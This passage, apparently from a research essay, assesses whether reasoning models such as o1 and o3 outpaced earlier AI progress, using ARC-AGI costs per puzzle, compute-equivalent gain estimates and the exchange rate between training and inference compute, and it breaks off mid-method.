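These two results refute the strong claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its starting point. They are weaker evidence about mathematics exams. A starting model has seen a great deal of school mathematics in training and probably very little about Manufactoria, so reinforcement learning has far more existing knowledge to draw out in mathematics. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a task lies to the starting model's limit. Training improves the model's choice among answers on tasks it can already do, and may produce new behavior on tasks near its limit.

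### From small open models to o1

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer and were trained for a few hundred or a few thousand steps. OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning o1 received, and nobody outside the company can run o1's starting model.

*LUMOS* (2026) found that the advantage of reinforcement learning over another kind of training narrowed substantially in a model with 32 billion parameters, and took this to mean that at larger scales the only advantage is needing fewer samples. If so, the skeptical account would fit o1 better than it fits the small models. But the 32-billion-parameter model already scored about 88% on GSM8K, which left little room for any advantage to show.

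OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 also doesn't show whether GPT-4o could already reach the answers. It reports GPT-4o's AIME score for a vote over 64 answers (13.4%), but not how often at least one of the 64 was correct (pass@64).

Zhang's small starting model scored 10.3% with one attempt on AIME problems, close to GPT-4o's 9.3%, and its pass@64 was 43.3%. If GPT-4o's curve had the same shape, at least one of its 64 answers would have been right on about as many problems as o1-preview solved with a single answer (44.6%), and matching o1's 74.4% would have taken more than 256 attempts, if GPT-4o could have reached it at all. This is only an illustration, because GPT-4o is a very different model and the exams only partly overlap. Still, GPT-4o's poor result in the vote doesn't rule out that it could have reached most of o1-preview's answers.

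## ARC-AGI: a comparison with published costs per task

OpenAI published o1's mathematics scores without revealing how much compute it had used. ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles used in the o3 results that Ord complained about, is better documented. Outside testers published a score and an estimated cost per puzzle for each o3 run, and programmers had already spent thousands of dollars getting older models to solve the same puzzles. This makes it possible to compare a reasoning model with a serious attempt using older models on a similar budget.

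François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to draw what the rule produces. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle has a different rule, and that solving them takes only ideas children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

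ARC-AGI puzzles suit repeated sampling much better than AIME problems do, because a user can reject bad attempts without an answer key. If a model writes its rules as programs, software can run them on the example pairs and discard any that fail. This check takes almost no compute, though a program that passes may still fail on the new grid.

### o3-preview's scores and what they cost

In September 2024, o1-preview solved 18% of the puzzles in a semi-private test set, which the organizers do not publish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14% and GPT-4o solved 5%, according to *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) from ARC Prize, which runs contests on the puzzles. The full version of o1 later solved 32%.

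That December, ARC Prize tested an unreleased version of o3, now known as o3-preview, on 100 semi-private puzzles. OpenAI chose the two settings. These are the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with the tokens per sample worked out from the totals:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
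| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 | $26.80 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 | $4,560 |

o3-preview got the last 12 points from about 170 times as many samples (ARC Prize puts the difference in compute at 172 times), not from longer chains of thought, since each sample was the same length in both runs. OpenAI did not disclose how the system turned the samples into an answer. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* describes the general method as running many chains of thought in parallel and then combining them by a vote or some other consensus.

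Each tenfold increase in samples raised the score by only about five points, and each additional puzzle solved cost roughly $38,000. On 400 public puzzles, the same change in settings raised the score from 82.8% to 91.5%. The larger run on those puzzles used about half as many tokens per sample as the smaller one, and ARC Prize did not explain why.

The dollar figures are estimates, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. ARC Prize multiplied the tokens by the price of another OpenAI model, and it has changed its choice of model twice. Recalculating from the token counts gives:

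| Price borrowed from | Price per million tokens | Cost with 6 samples | Cost with 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $26.80 | $4,560 |

The o1 row roughly matches ARC Prize's original estimate of about $3,000 for the larger run. The o1-pro row matches the revision to around $30,000 that BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported in 2025. ARC Prize's table now uses o3-pro's price, except for the 6-sample run on public puzzles, which is still listed at $167 based on o1-pro's price and would be about $22 at o3-pro's. The estimated cost therefore rose tenfold and then fell most of the way back, although the computation did not change.

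### Older models on a similar budget

Months before o3-preview, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and used software to test them on the puzzle's examples. The method scored 43%, according to ARC Prize, while GPT-4o's direct answers scored 5%. Greenblatt's score rose log-linearly with the number of programs. On this test, repeated sampling from GPT-4o beat o1's best score by 11 points.

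Jeremy Berman, a programmer, went further with Claude 3.5 Sonnet late in 2024. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, his own account, describes a system that works like selective breeding:

1. The model writes a batch of Python functions, each meant to turn an input grid into the right output grid.
2. Software runs every function on the example pairs. It counts how many examples the function gets exactly right and, for the rest, how many individual cells.
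3. The best functions go into new prompts that ask the model to improve them. Some prompts combine several functions, so that the set covers as many of the examples as possible.
4. The cycle stops when functions fit all the examples or after a fixed number of rounds, and the system submits the outputs of the two best.

Berman's system could generate up to 500 functions per puzzle and scored 53.6%, a record on ARC Prize's public leaderboard. The model alone had scored 14%. Most of the improvement probably came from generating and checking many functions, because breeding new functions from earlier ones added little in Berman's trial. With 200 model calls on each of 60 training puzzles, four rounds of breeding solved 45 puzzles and a single large batch solved 42.

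The leaderboard's rules allowed Berman to spend $10,000 on 500 puzzles, or $20 each. The 6-sample run of o3-preview scored 22 points higher than Berman's entry and would have cost $20 to $27 per puzzle at o1's or o3-pro's price. At o1-pro's price it would have cost ten times Berman's limit, so the comparison would no longer be at equal cost.

Berman's system had the advantage of an outside checker, since software could run its candidate solutions on the examples. Chollet guessed that o3-preview searched through plans written in ordinary language, which software cannot run, so another model would have to judge them. Giving the older model a checker is still fair on this test, since any user could set one up. The checker makes o3-preview's lead more impressive, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how o3-preview chose its answers.

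o3-preview had a different advantage. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 of the 400 puzzles. The organizers publish those puzzles for this purpose, so the training broke no rule, but o1 had no such preparation and Berman used Claude as Anthropic sold it. ARC Prize did not get to test a version of o3-preview without the training.

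The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is the closest available substitute for that missing test. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI did not train the released model directly on the puzzles, though the model had probably seen some of them online. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. By June, ARC Prize had a full result for high effort, 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle. That is 15 points below o3-preview's cheaper run, but training on the puzzles may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI also said that the released model could not use as much inference compute as o3-preview had.

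Released o3 scored seven points higher than Berman's system at a fortieth of his budget, with no outside checker. Seven points on about 100 puzzles could be partly luck, so the safer conclusion is that o3 matched his score for far less money. o3's price was probably lower by June than at release. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, ARC Prize listed o3 at $2.52 per puzzle at medium effort in April and $0.83 at high effort in June, although high effort normally uses more tokens. Even if o3 had cost five times as much on the original puzzles, it would have matched Berman's score for about an eighth of his $20.

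The June table also includes two xAI models that cost almost the same per puzzle. Grok 3, a large non-reasoning model, scored 5.5% at 0.93 cents per puzzle. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons before answering, scored 16.5% at 0.99 cents on low effort. Repeated sampling could not have closed this gap at the same cost, because about a cent would not have covered a second answer from Grok 3.

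### Chollet's step change and Ord's objection

In ARC Prize's December 2024 announcement, Chollet called o3-preview a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". OpenAI's general models had taken four years to go from 0% on ARC-AGI with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and he thought no amount of extra compute would have taken GPT-4 to o3-preview's scores. He considered o3 a different kind of system because it could combine what it knew into a new method while working on a puzzle, whereas earlier models could only retrieve and apply methods they had memorized.

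His choice of trend makes the jump look misleadingly large because it uses a low-compute score of 5% for GPT-4o, which Greenblatt had already raised to 43%. On that trend, GPT models gained about 1.25 points a year, so another 71 points would have taken more than 50 years.

The trend looks different when measured by the best score from any method. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that brute-force program search with no language model won the 2020 contest with 20%. Four years later the winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% by training a model further on each puzzle's examples before it answered. That is a gain of about eight points a year, which would put o3-preview's 75.7% two and a half years ahead of the trend. The real lead was probably smaller, because progress had sped up in 2024. The organizers also calculated that a large combination of low-compute contest entries could score 81%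 on the private puzzles. These comparisons are rough because the private and semi-private sets are not identical.

Chollet was right that no earlier system had matched o3-preview within that leaderboard's budget. His case was weaker for attributing the whole difference to a new kind of model, since part of it came from training on puzzles and, in the larger run, part came from using 1,024 samples.

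Ord objected that nobody could compare o1 and o3-preview at equal cost. He thought their points probably lay on different curves, with o3-preview's the better one. o1 had already improved on o1-preview, and he estimated that it reached a given score for about a third of the cost. But he thought the data were so weak that they should barely change people's views of AI progress.

He instead measured how many years early the result came. The larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle by the estimates of the time, a thousand times what an untrained person would charge. With costs falling fourfold a year, that made it about five years early. His best guess was that AI systems would pass o3-preview's 88% at human-level cost in less than six years, though he was confident it would take years.

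### Testing the five-year estimate

The cost fell much sooner than Ord expected. In December 2025, the software developer Simon Willison quoted ARC Prize's announcement that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize calculated that this was about 390 times more efficient than o3-preview's larger run a year earlier.

At Ord's rate of fourfold a year, a 390-fold fall would take 4.3 years, but it took one. o3-preview's price is uncertain, but the fall still outpaces Ord's trend if o1's or o1-pro's price is used instead. With o1's price the fall is about 290-fold, which would take 4.1 years at Ord's rate, and with o1-pro's it is about 2,900-fold, which would take 5.8. At the pace of that first year, a thousandfold gap would close in about 14 months.

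GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than a person, whether at Ord's assumed $3 or the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid. Systems became cheaper than a person during 2026. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI releases, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts a later OpenAI model above 90% at a negligible cost per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Anthropic's model at 97.5%, which leaves almost no room for further gains on these puzzles. Ord's forecast of under six years was therefore correct by a margin of more than four years, but his central estimate of five was far too long.

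A better test of what he wanted to know is the score that a fixed budget buys. Four models happen to have cost very nearly 50 cents per puzzle:

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the Gemini 3 Pro figures from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro matched the score of o3-preview's cheaper run eleven months later at about a fiftieth of the cost, or a four-hundredth if o3-preview is priced at o1-pro's rate.

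These results weaken Ord's timetable more than they weaken his criticism. He was right that nobody should have credited the rise from 32% to 88% to three months of better algorithms, since about 12 of those points came from running more samples. But he wrongly assumed that the cost would fall at the general rate, even though he had warned that a rate for training savings might not carry over to inference. On a fourfold trend, GPT-5.2 Pro arrived more than three years early. Anyone who uses Ord's trend to shrink the jump in December 2024 therefore has to accept a large jump over the following year.

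### What the falling cost includes

The 390-fold figure overstates the later models' improvement because it starts from such an inefficient run. Near the top of its curve, o3-preview gained only about five points per tenfold increase in samples. A new model that scored 12 points higher at every budget would therefore reach 87.5% at about 1/170 of the cost. Where the curve is nearly flat, even a moderate improvement in score produces a huge saving. The roughly fiftyfold saving at 75% is less affected by this and still amounts to nearly three years of progress at Ord's rate.

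Some of the fall may also come from price cuts rather than savings in compute, as o3's apparent price drop between April and June 2025 illustrates. Costs for some models are guesses because, as with o3-preview, no price had been set. The addendum lists Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that thinks for longer, at 87.5% for a "presumed" cost of about $44, because Google had not yet priced it.

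Developers' growing familiarity with the puzzles is a more serious problem. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct names for the puzzles' colors while reasoning, although the test gave it only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. They concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, but could not determine whether that was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the AI company Poetiq also found that many models did much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones.

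Specialized training can replace a great deal of compute on puzzles like these. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% after training only on ARC-style puzzles, compared with 32% for o1. This does not mean that it reasons better than o1 in general. Part of the fall in cost among the commercial models may likewise come from preparation for this one test, and that saving would not carry over to a customer's other problems.

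ARC-AGI-2 gives a partial check, because ARC Prize released it only in March 2025. The released o3 scored below 3% on it that April, so whatever ability Chollet saw in o3-preview did not extend far beyond the original puzzles, at least in the version customers could buy. Scores at similar prices have since risen quickly on ARC-AGI-2 too. o3 at high effort scored 6.5% at $0.83 per puzzle in June 2025, GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 that November. Familiarity may have helped here too, since Chollet and colleagues think models now overfit both sets.

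Since Berman's entry, software that searches for and checks solutions has continued to raise scores, for reasoning models as well as older ones. Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a system that proposes, tests and revises solutions, and ARC Prize confirmed that this raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Berman's later system, built on xAI's reasoning model Grok 4, scored 79.6% on the original puzzles, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), compared with about 68% for Grok 4 alone. A similar system by Eric Pang reached 77.1% at an estimated $2.56 per puzzle, about a tenth of the cost of o3-preview's cheaper run, which scored nearly the same.

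Better software can raise a model's score without raising the cost. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments that a model has to explore. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 in total when it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 99.9% for $19,000, at a lower effort setting, when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

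## Compute-equivalent gain: the improvement expressed as extra training compute

The ARC-AGI results give a cost for each score, but only for one kind of puzzle. Researchers who want a single unit for gains on many tests often use training compute. Before reasoning models, training with more compute was the most dependable way to raise a model's scores, so researchers can estimate how many times its original training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They call that ratio the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. An improvement with a CEG of 5 helps a model as much as five times the training compute would.

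Extra training compute is a useful unit because people already measure much of AI progress in it. Developers keep using more compute for training, and better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given score. If reasoning training improved scores as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, one can work out how long those trends would have taken to deliver the same gain.

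### From a test score to an amount of compute

Ho and Berg, of Epoch AI, published an estimate for early reasoning models in August 2025. Their method has five steps:

1. Take one developer's family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and list each model's test score and pre-training compute (the compute for the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text).
2. Fit an S-curve that turns pre-training compute into a score.
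3. Pair a reasoning model with the non-reasoning model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
4. Find the point where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
5. Divide that by the non-reasoning model's compute.

The arithmetic is easier with log-odds. For a score p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.21 at 77% and 2.20 at 90%. Plotted this way against the logarithm of compute, an S-curve becomes a straight line. If the log-odds rise by s with every tenfold increase in compute, then

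CEG = 10^((log-odds of the reasoning model − log-odds of the non-reasoning model) / s)

Suppose that s is 1.27, an invented figure. Going from 50% to 77% then takes 1.21 / 1.27 = 0.95 tenfold increases, and 10^0.95 is about 9. The two scores are close to the ones OpenAI reported for GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond. This table shows what other slopes and scores would give, always starting from 50%:

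| Reasoning model's score | s = 0.9 | s = 1.27 | s = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8x | 2.1x | 1.7x |
| 70% | 8.7x | 4.6x | 3.1x |
| 77% | 22x | 9x | 5x |
| 90% | 276x | 54x | 20x |

The estimated gain depends heavily on the slope, which comes from only a handful of models. The estimate also becomes very sensitive to small score changes near the top of a test. Even at 77%, a GPQA Diamond score is uncertain by about three points either way because the test has only 198 questions, and that uncertainty alone puts the gain anywhere from 7x to 12x.

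### About tenfold on three tests, and nothing on some others

Ho and Berg found a gain of about 9x for o1 at high effort on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, a mock AIME and competition problems from MATH. They also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can think before answering. The estimates ran from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

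The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were paired with, but on these tests their improvement was equivalent to training with about ten times as much compute.

The size of the gain varied with the test and the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 thinking tokens, gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on the MATH problems, while Claude gained more on MATH.

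Reasoning models made essentially no progress on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch had scores from suitable pairs of models. They gained more than five points on most of the others. The two clearest cases of little or no progress were GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also reportedly found that o1-preview improved little on personal writing and editing. The compute-equivalent gain for such tasks is about 1.

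Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer, and that some tests depend more on how well a model understands images, but they found counterexamples to both. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model with a reputation for good writing, on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers. Reasoning models also do notably better on VPCT, which uses images too.

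One benchmark in ten probably understates how much real work would see little gain. Test designers prefer questions with short, checkable answers because they are easy to grade, and these are also the easiest questions to use in reasoning training. A sample of office tasks might contain many more like the fiction test.

### How the gain compares with earlier improvements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as giving it a calculator or having it choose among several answers. Their definition requires both models to use their compute as efficiently as possible, because otherwise the ratio would also reflect wasted compute.

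They ran no experiments of their own. Often they could only find a lower limit, by looking for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger one that didn't. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was more than 20. These are some of their estimates:

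| Technique | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting for a chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | 10x |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Cleaner science data plus majority vote | over 2,000 on two mathematics tests, over 6 on two science tests | 10% | over 64x on mathematics, over 16x on science |
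| Training to follow instructions | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

A tenfold gain is fairly ordinary among these techniques. Ho and Berg agree that the gain from reasoning was about as large as those from many earlier techniques, but think it was unusually broad. A CEG of 10 still doesn't make o1 equivalent to GPT-4o with ten times the training compute because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, more training compute tends to help with almost everything, while most of these techniques help in particular areas.

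Ho and Berg also thought the gain was plausibly larger than that from the Transformer, the network design behind all the models discussed here, but other estimates make that doubtful. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, puts the Transformer's gain at 10x to 50x or more at large scale. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that AI companies often find improvements worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and "every once in a while" about 10x. Reasoning training fits the 10x group.

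Such rankings are hard to pin down because a CEG varies with scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that the gap was about 77 times at the scale of 2017 training runs. The tenfold figure for reasoning training therefore applies to models about as large as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at the scale of GPT-2 it might have been close to 1.

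### Errors in both directions

The most serious omission from Ho and Berg's tenfold figure is inference compute. Davidson and colleagues listed the extra inference compute next to each of their gains. By Ho and Berg's own token counts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20, so the reasoning version generated roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the older model.

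The estimate is also biased downward because the larger models in a family are usually newer. They have better algorithms and data as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes their whole improvement to compute. It therefore underestimates how much extra compute would be needed to reach o1's score. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in notable training runs has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. If better algorithms had also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance threefold a year, growth in compute would account for only about 56% of the improvement on a log scale. Correcting for that would raise the hypothetical 9x gain to almost 50x.

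The pairing of reasoning models with their base models is partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 from the later GPT-4.1, in which case some of its lead over GPT-4o came from a better starting model. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ho and Berg had to assume that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training. They could not use other families because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a curve, and nobody outside Google had good compute figures for Gemini.

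A large CEG can also imply a model that nobody could build. Ho and Berg acknowledge that using a hundred times GPT-4o's training compute might require more text than exists. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up to the 2023 work, lists among its limitations problems with the CEG and reliance on an ill-defined "average task".

GPT-4.5 comes close to being a real example of the hypothetical model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one ability scale, on which GPT-4o is at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and o1 at high effort at 2.28. OpenAI likely trained GPT-4.5 with more compute than o1, yet GPT-4.5 got only about 60% of the way from GPT-4o to o1. By the reasoning Davidson and colleagues applied to Toolformer, o1's compute-equivalent gain was therefore larger than the ratio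 of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's. OpenAI has published neither figure, so this comparison can't put a number on the gain, but it is good evidence that the gain was substantial.

### Charging for the extra tokens

A fair estimate would subtract the gain from the extra tokens alone. This requires knowing how much inference compute must increase to replace a tenfold increase in training compute.

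The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. AlphaZero searches through possible moves before each turn, and Jones could vary both the length of training and the size of the search. On the largest board, ten times as much training let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This trade held until the search was down to a single position.

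Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily, since a single search uses far less compute than training. He reasoned that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended this to language models. They expected 10 to 100 times the inference compute to replace a tenfold increase in training compute in most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or narrow skills. Where software can check answers with little compute, as in programming, they thought developers could cut training compute by a factor of a thousand or more, but would need 100,000 to a million times the inference compute. They had low confidence in this estimate, which extended a curve to twice the range of the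 data behind it.

In August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla checked the rate on newer models. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those with more training compute needed 111,300. He gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25x, but his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference compute was probably smaller still, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token.

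If it takes R times the inference compute to replace tenfold training, then I times the tokens are worth

I^(1 / log₁₀ R)

in training compute. Dividing the CEG by this leaves the part of the gain that the extra tokens don't explain. For Claude's 20 to 60 times as many tokens and a tenfold gain, the results are:

| Inference compute that replaces tenfold training | Worth of 20x tokens | Worth of 60x tokens | Gain left over |
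|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 4.5x | 7.7x | 1.3x to 2.2x |
| 25x | 8.5x | 19x | 0.5x to 1.2x |
| 15x | 13x | 33x | 0.3x to 0.8x |

At any of these rates, the extra tokens explain most or all of the gain. A remainder below 1 means the reasoning model gained less from its tokens than the exchange rate predicts. This is the best quantitative case that reasoning models were on trend and that their developers had only used a known trade-off between training and inference compute.

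The weakness is that an exchange rate measured on some models may not apply to the one in question. When OpenAI took a vote over 64 of GPT-4o's answers, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose by only 5.5 points. With the invented slope of 1.27, that equals about 1.5 times the training compute, while the rates in the table predict at least 8 times. GPT-4o was very bad at turning inference compute into accuracy on this test, at least by voting. Subtracting the extra tokens at a rate taken from Hex programs or from recent models, many of which have had reasoning training, wrongly assumes that GPT-4o could use those tokens as well.

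The correction is therefore reasonable for judging whether the field as a whole got more from its compute than its usual trade-offs offered. It is far too large for estimating what OpenAI could have got from GPT-4o without reasoning training, and the figure for that purpose is much closer to the uncorrected 9x.

The exchange rate also compares proportional changes in compute, not total amounts. Training GPT-3 took as much compute as generating about a trillion tokens, so a researcher with a few hard problems can use 15 times as much inference compute and add almost nothing to the total. A company serving the public can't, because its inference total is much larger. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that 300 million people asking one question a day would use about ten times GPT-3's training compute in a year of inference.

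### How many years a tenfold gain is worth

Software progress, meaning better algorithms and data, cuts the training compute needed for a given ability each year. As with costs at equal score, dividing the logarithm of the gain by the logarithm of that yearly saving gives the number of years. The last column takes off the four months between GPT-4o's release and o1's announcement, when ordinary progress would have filled some of the gap:

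| Basis of the rate | Yearly saving | Years for a 10x gain | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3x | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Many benchmarks on one scale | 6x | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Epoch's best guess, all training | 10x | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 (median) | 16x | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The same, weighted average | 60x | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A gain of 100x, the top of Ho and Berg's range, would take twice as long in every row, and a gain of 1x would take no time.

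The threefold rate, which Ord also used, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper fits a formula for how accurately models predict text and deliberately leaves out later improvements such as chain-of-thought prompting. The sixfold rate is the main result from Ho and colleagues' combined scale, but other methods applied to the same work give 10x and 20x. A 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI collects these estimates, whose error margins run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x, though he says he might answer differently on another day.

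The highest rates come from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level on a widely used index of AI ability, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. Rates ranged from 2.1x to nearly 30,000x a year across levels, with a median of 16x. An average using his own weights was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Overall, he expected about 20x for the following year.

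Scher's rates measure how quickly others match an ability after someone first achieves it. Catching up is easier than being first, partly because a small model can learn from a large one's output. DistilBERT, an example from the Epoch newsletter, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. o1 was at the frontier when it appeared and had no better model to copy, so the catch-up rates are the wrong trend to compare it with.

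These estimates also include the gain in dispute, because many of the later models in Scher's data had reasoning training. One reader pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 41 on the index without thinking and 50 with it, so a model from the same training run can reach a higher level just by using more inference compute. Another argued that training compute was a good proxy for total cost until reasoning models arrived. Scher replied that nobody would exclude the Transformer from a history of algorithmic progress because later models were more likely to use it, but accepted that extra inference compute might make the comparison unfair. Scher's reply is reasonable if the aim is to describe progress since 2023. But testing whether o1 was ahead of the earlier trend requires a rate from before o1, and only the threefold estimate provides one. That estimate is probably too low, because it omits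 all the earlier techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied.

Some researchers doubt even the threefold figure. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured progress to two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The smaller improvements they tested added up to less than 10x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) builds on this to argue that changes to the core learning method since 2018 have been worth less than 10x in total, or about 30% a year. At that pace a tenfold gain would take almost nine years. But its author, who says he is no expert on the subject, puts reasoning in a separate category of changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency, so he would presumably reject converting reasoning gains into extra training compute.

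The years in the table compare reasoning training with other software progress. The comparison can also include growth in training compute, which has driven much of the field's improvement. Ho and Berg's curve already contains both effects, because the newer models in a family had more compute and better algorithms. With compute growing 4.1 times a year, the GPT family would have moved along its curve to a score equivalent to 10x more training compute in about 1.6 years. Ho and colleagues' scale gives a shorter time of about 11 months, since the best models on it have gained 0.55 units a year and o1 at high effort is 0.51 units above GPT-4o. That rate includes the gains from o1 and its successors, so the lead over the earlier trend was probably longer.

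## How much came from training and how much from longer reasoning

The tenfold compute-equivalent gain combines the effects of reasoning training and longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the best public data for separating them, because users can turn its extended thinking off, and Epoch AI recorded its scores and average output length at several settings.

Two analyses have tried to separate the gains due to training from those due to longer reasoning. Both assume that Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet by applying reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, both analyses wrongly attribute those gains to reasoning training.

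### Two divisions of the same gain

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using one version of 3.7 without extended thinking and three with it. They divided the gains with extended thinking by the gain without it to isolate the effect of extended thinking. Reasoning training and extended thinking contributed about equally. In a tenfold gain, each would account for a factor of about 3.2, since the factors multiply.

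But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the training half of this split includes some longer reasoning. Ho and Berg acknowledged that thinking length affects their estimates but did not adjust the split for it. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, made the adjustment in October 2025 with the same Epoch data. His method has four steps:

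1. Plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on a test against its average output tokens, on a logarithmic axis, with one point for each thinking setting.
2. Draw a straight line through the points.
3. Find the height of the line at the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used.
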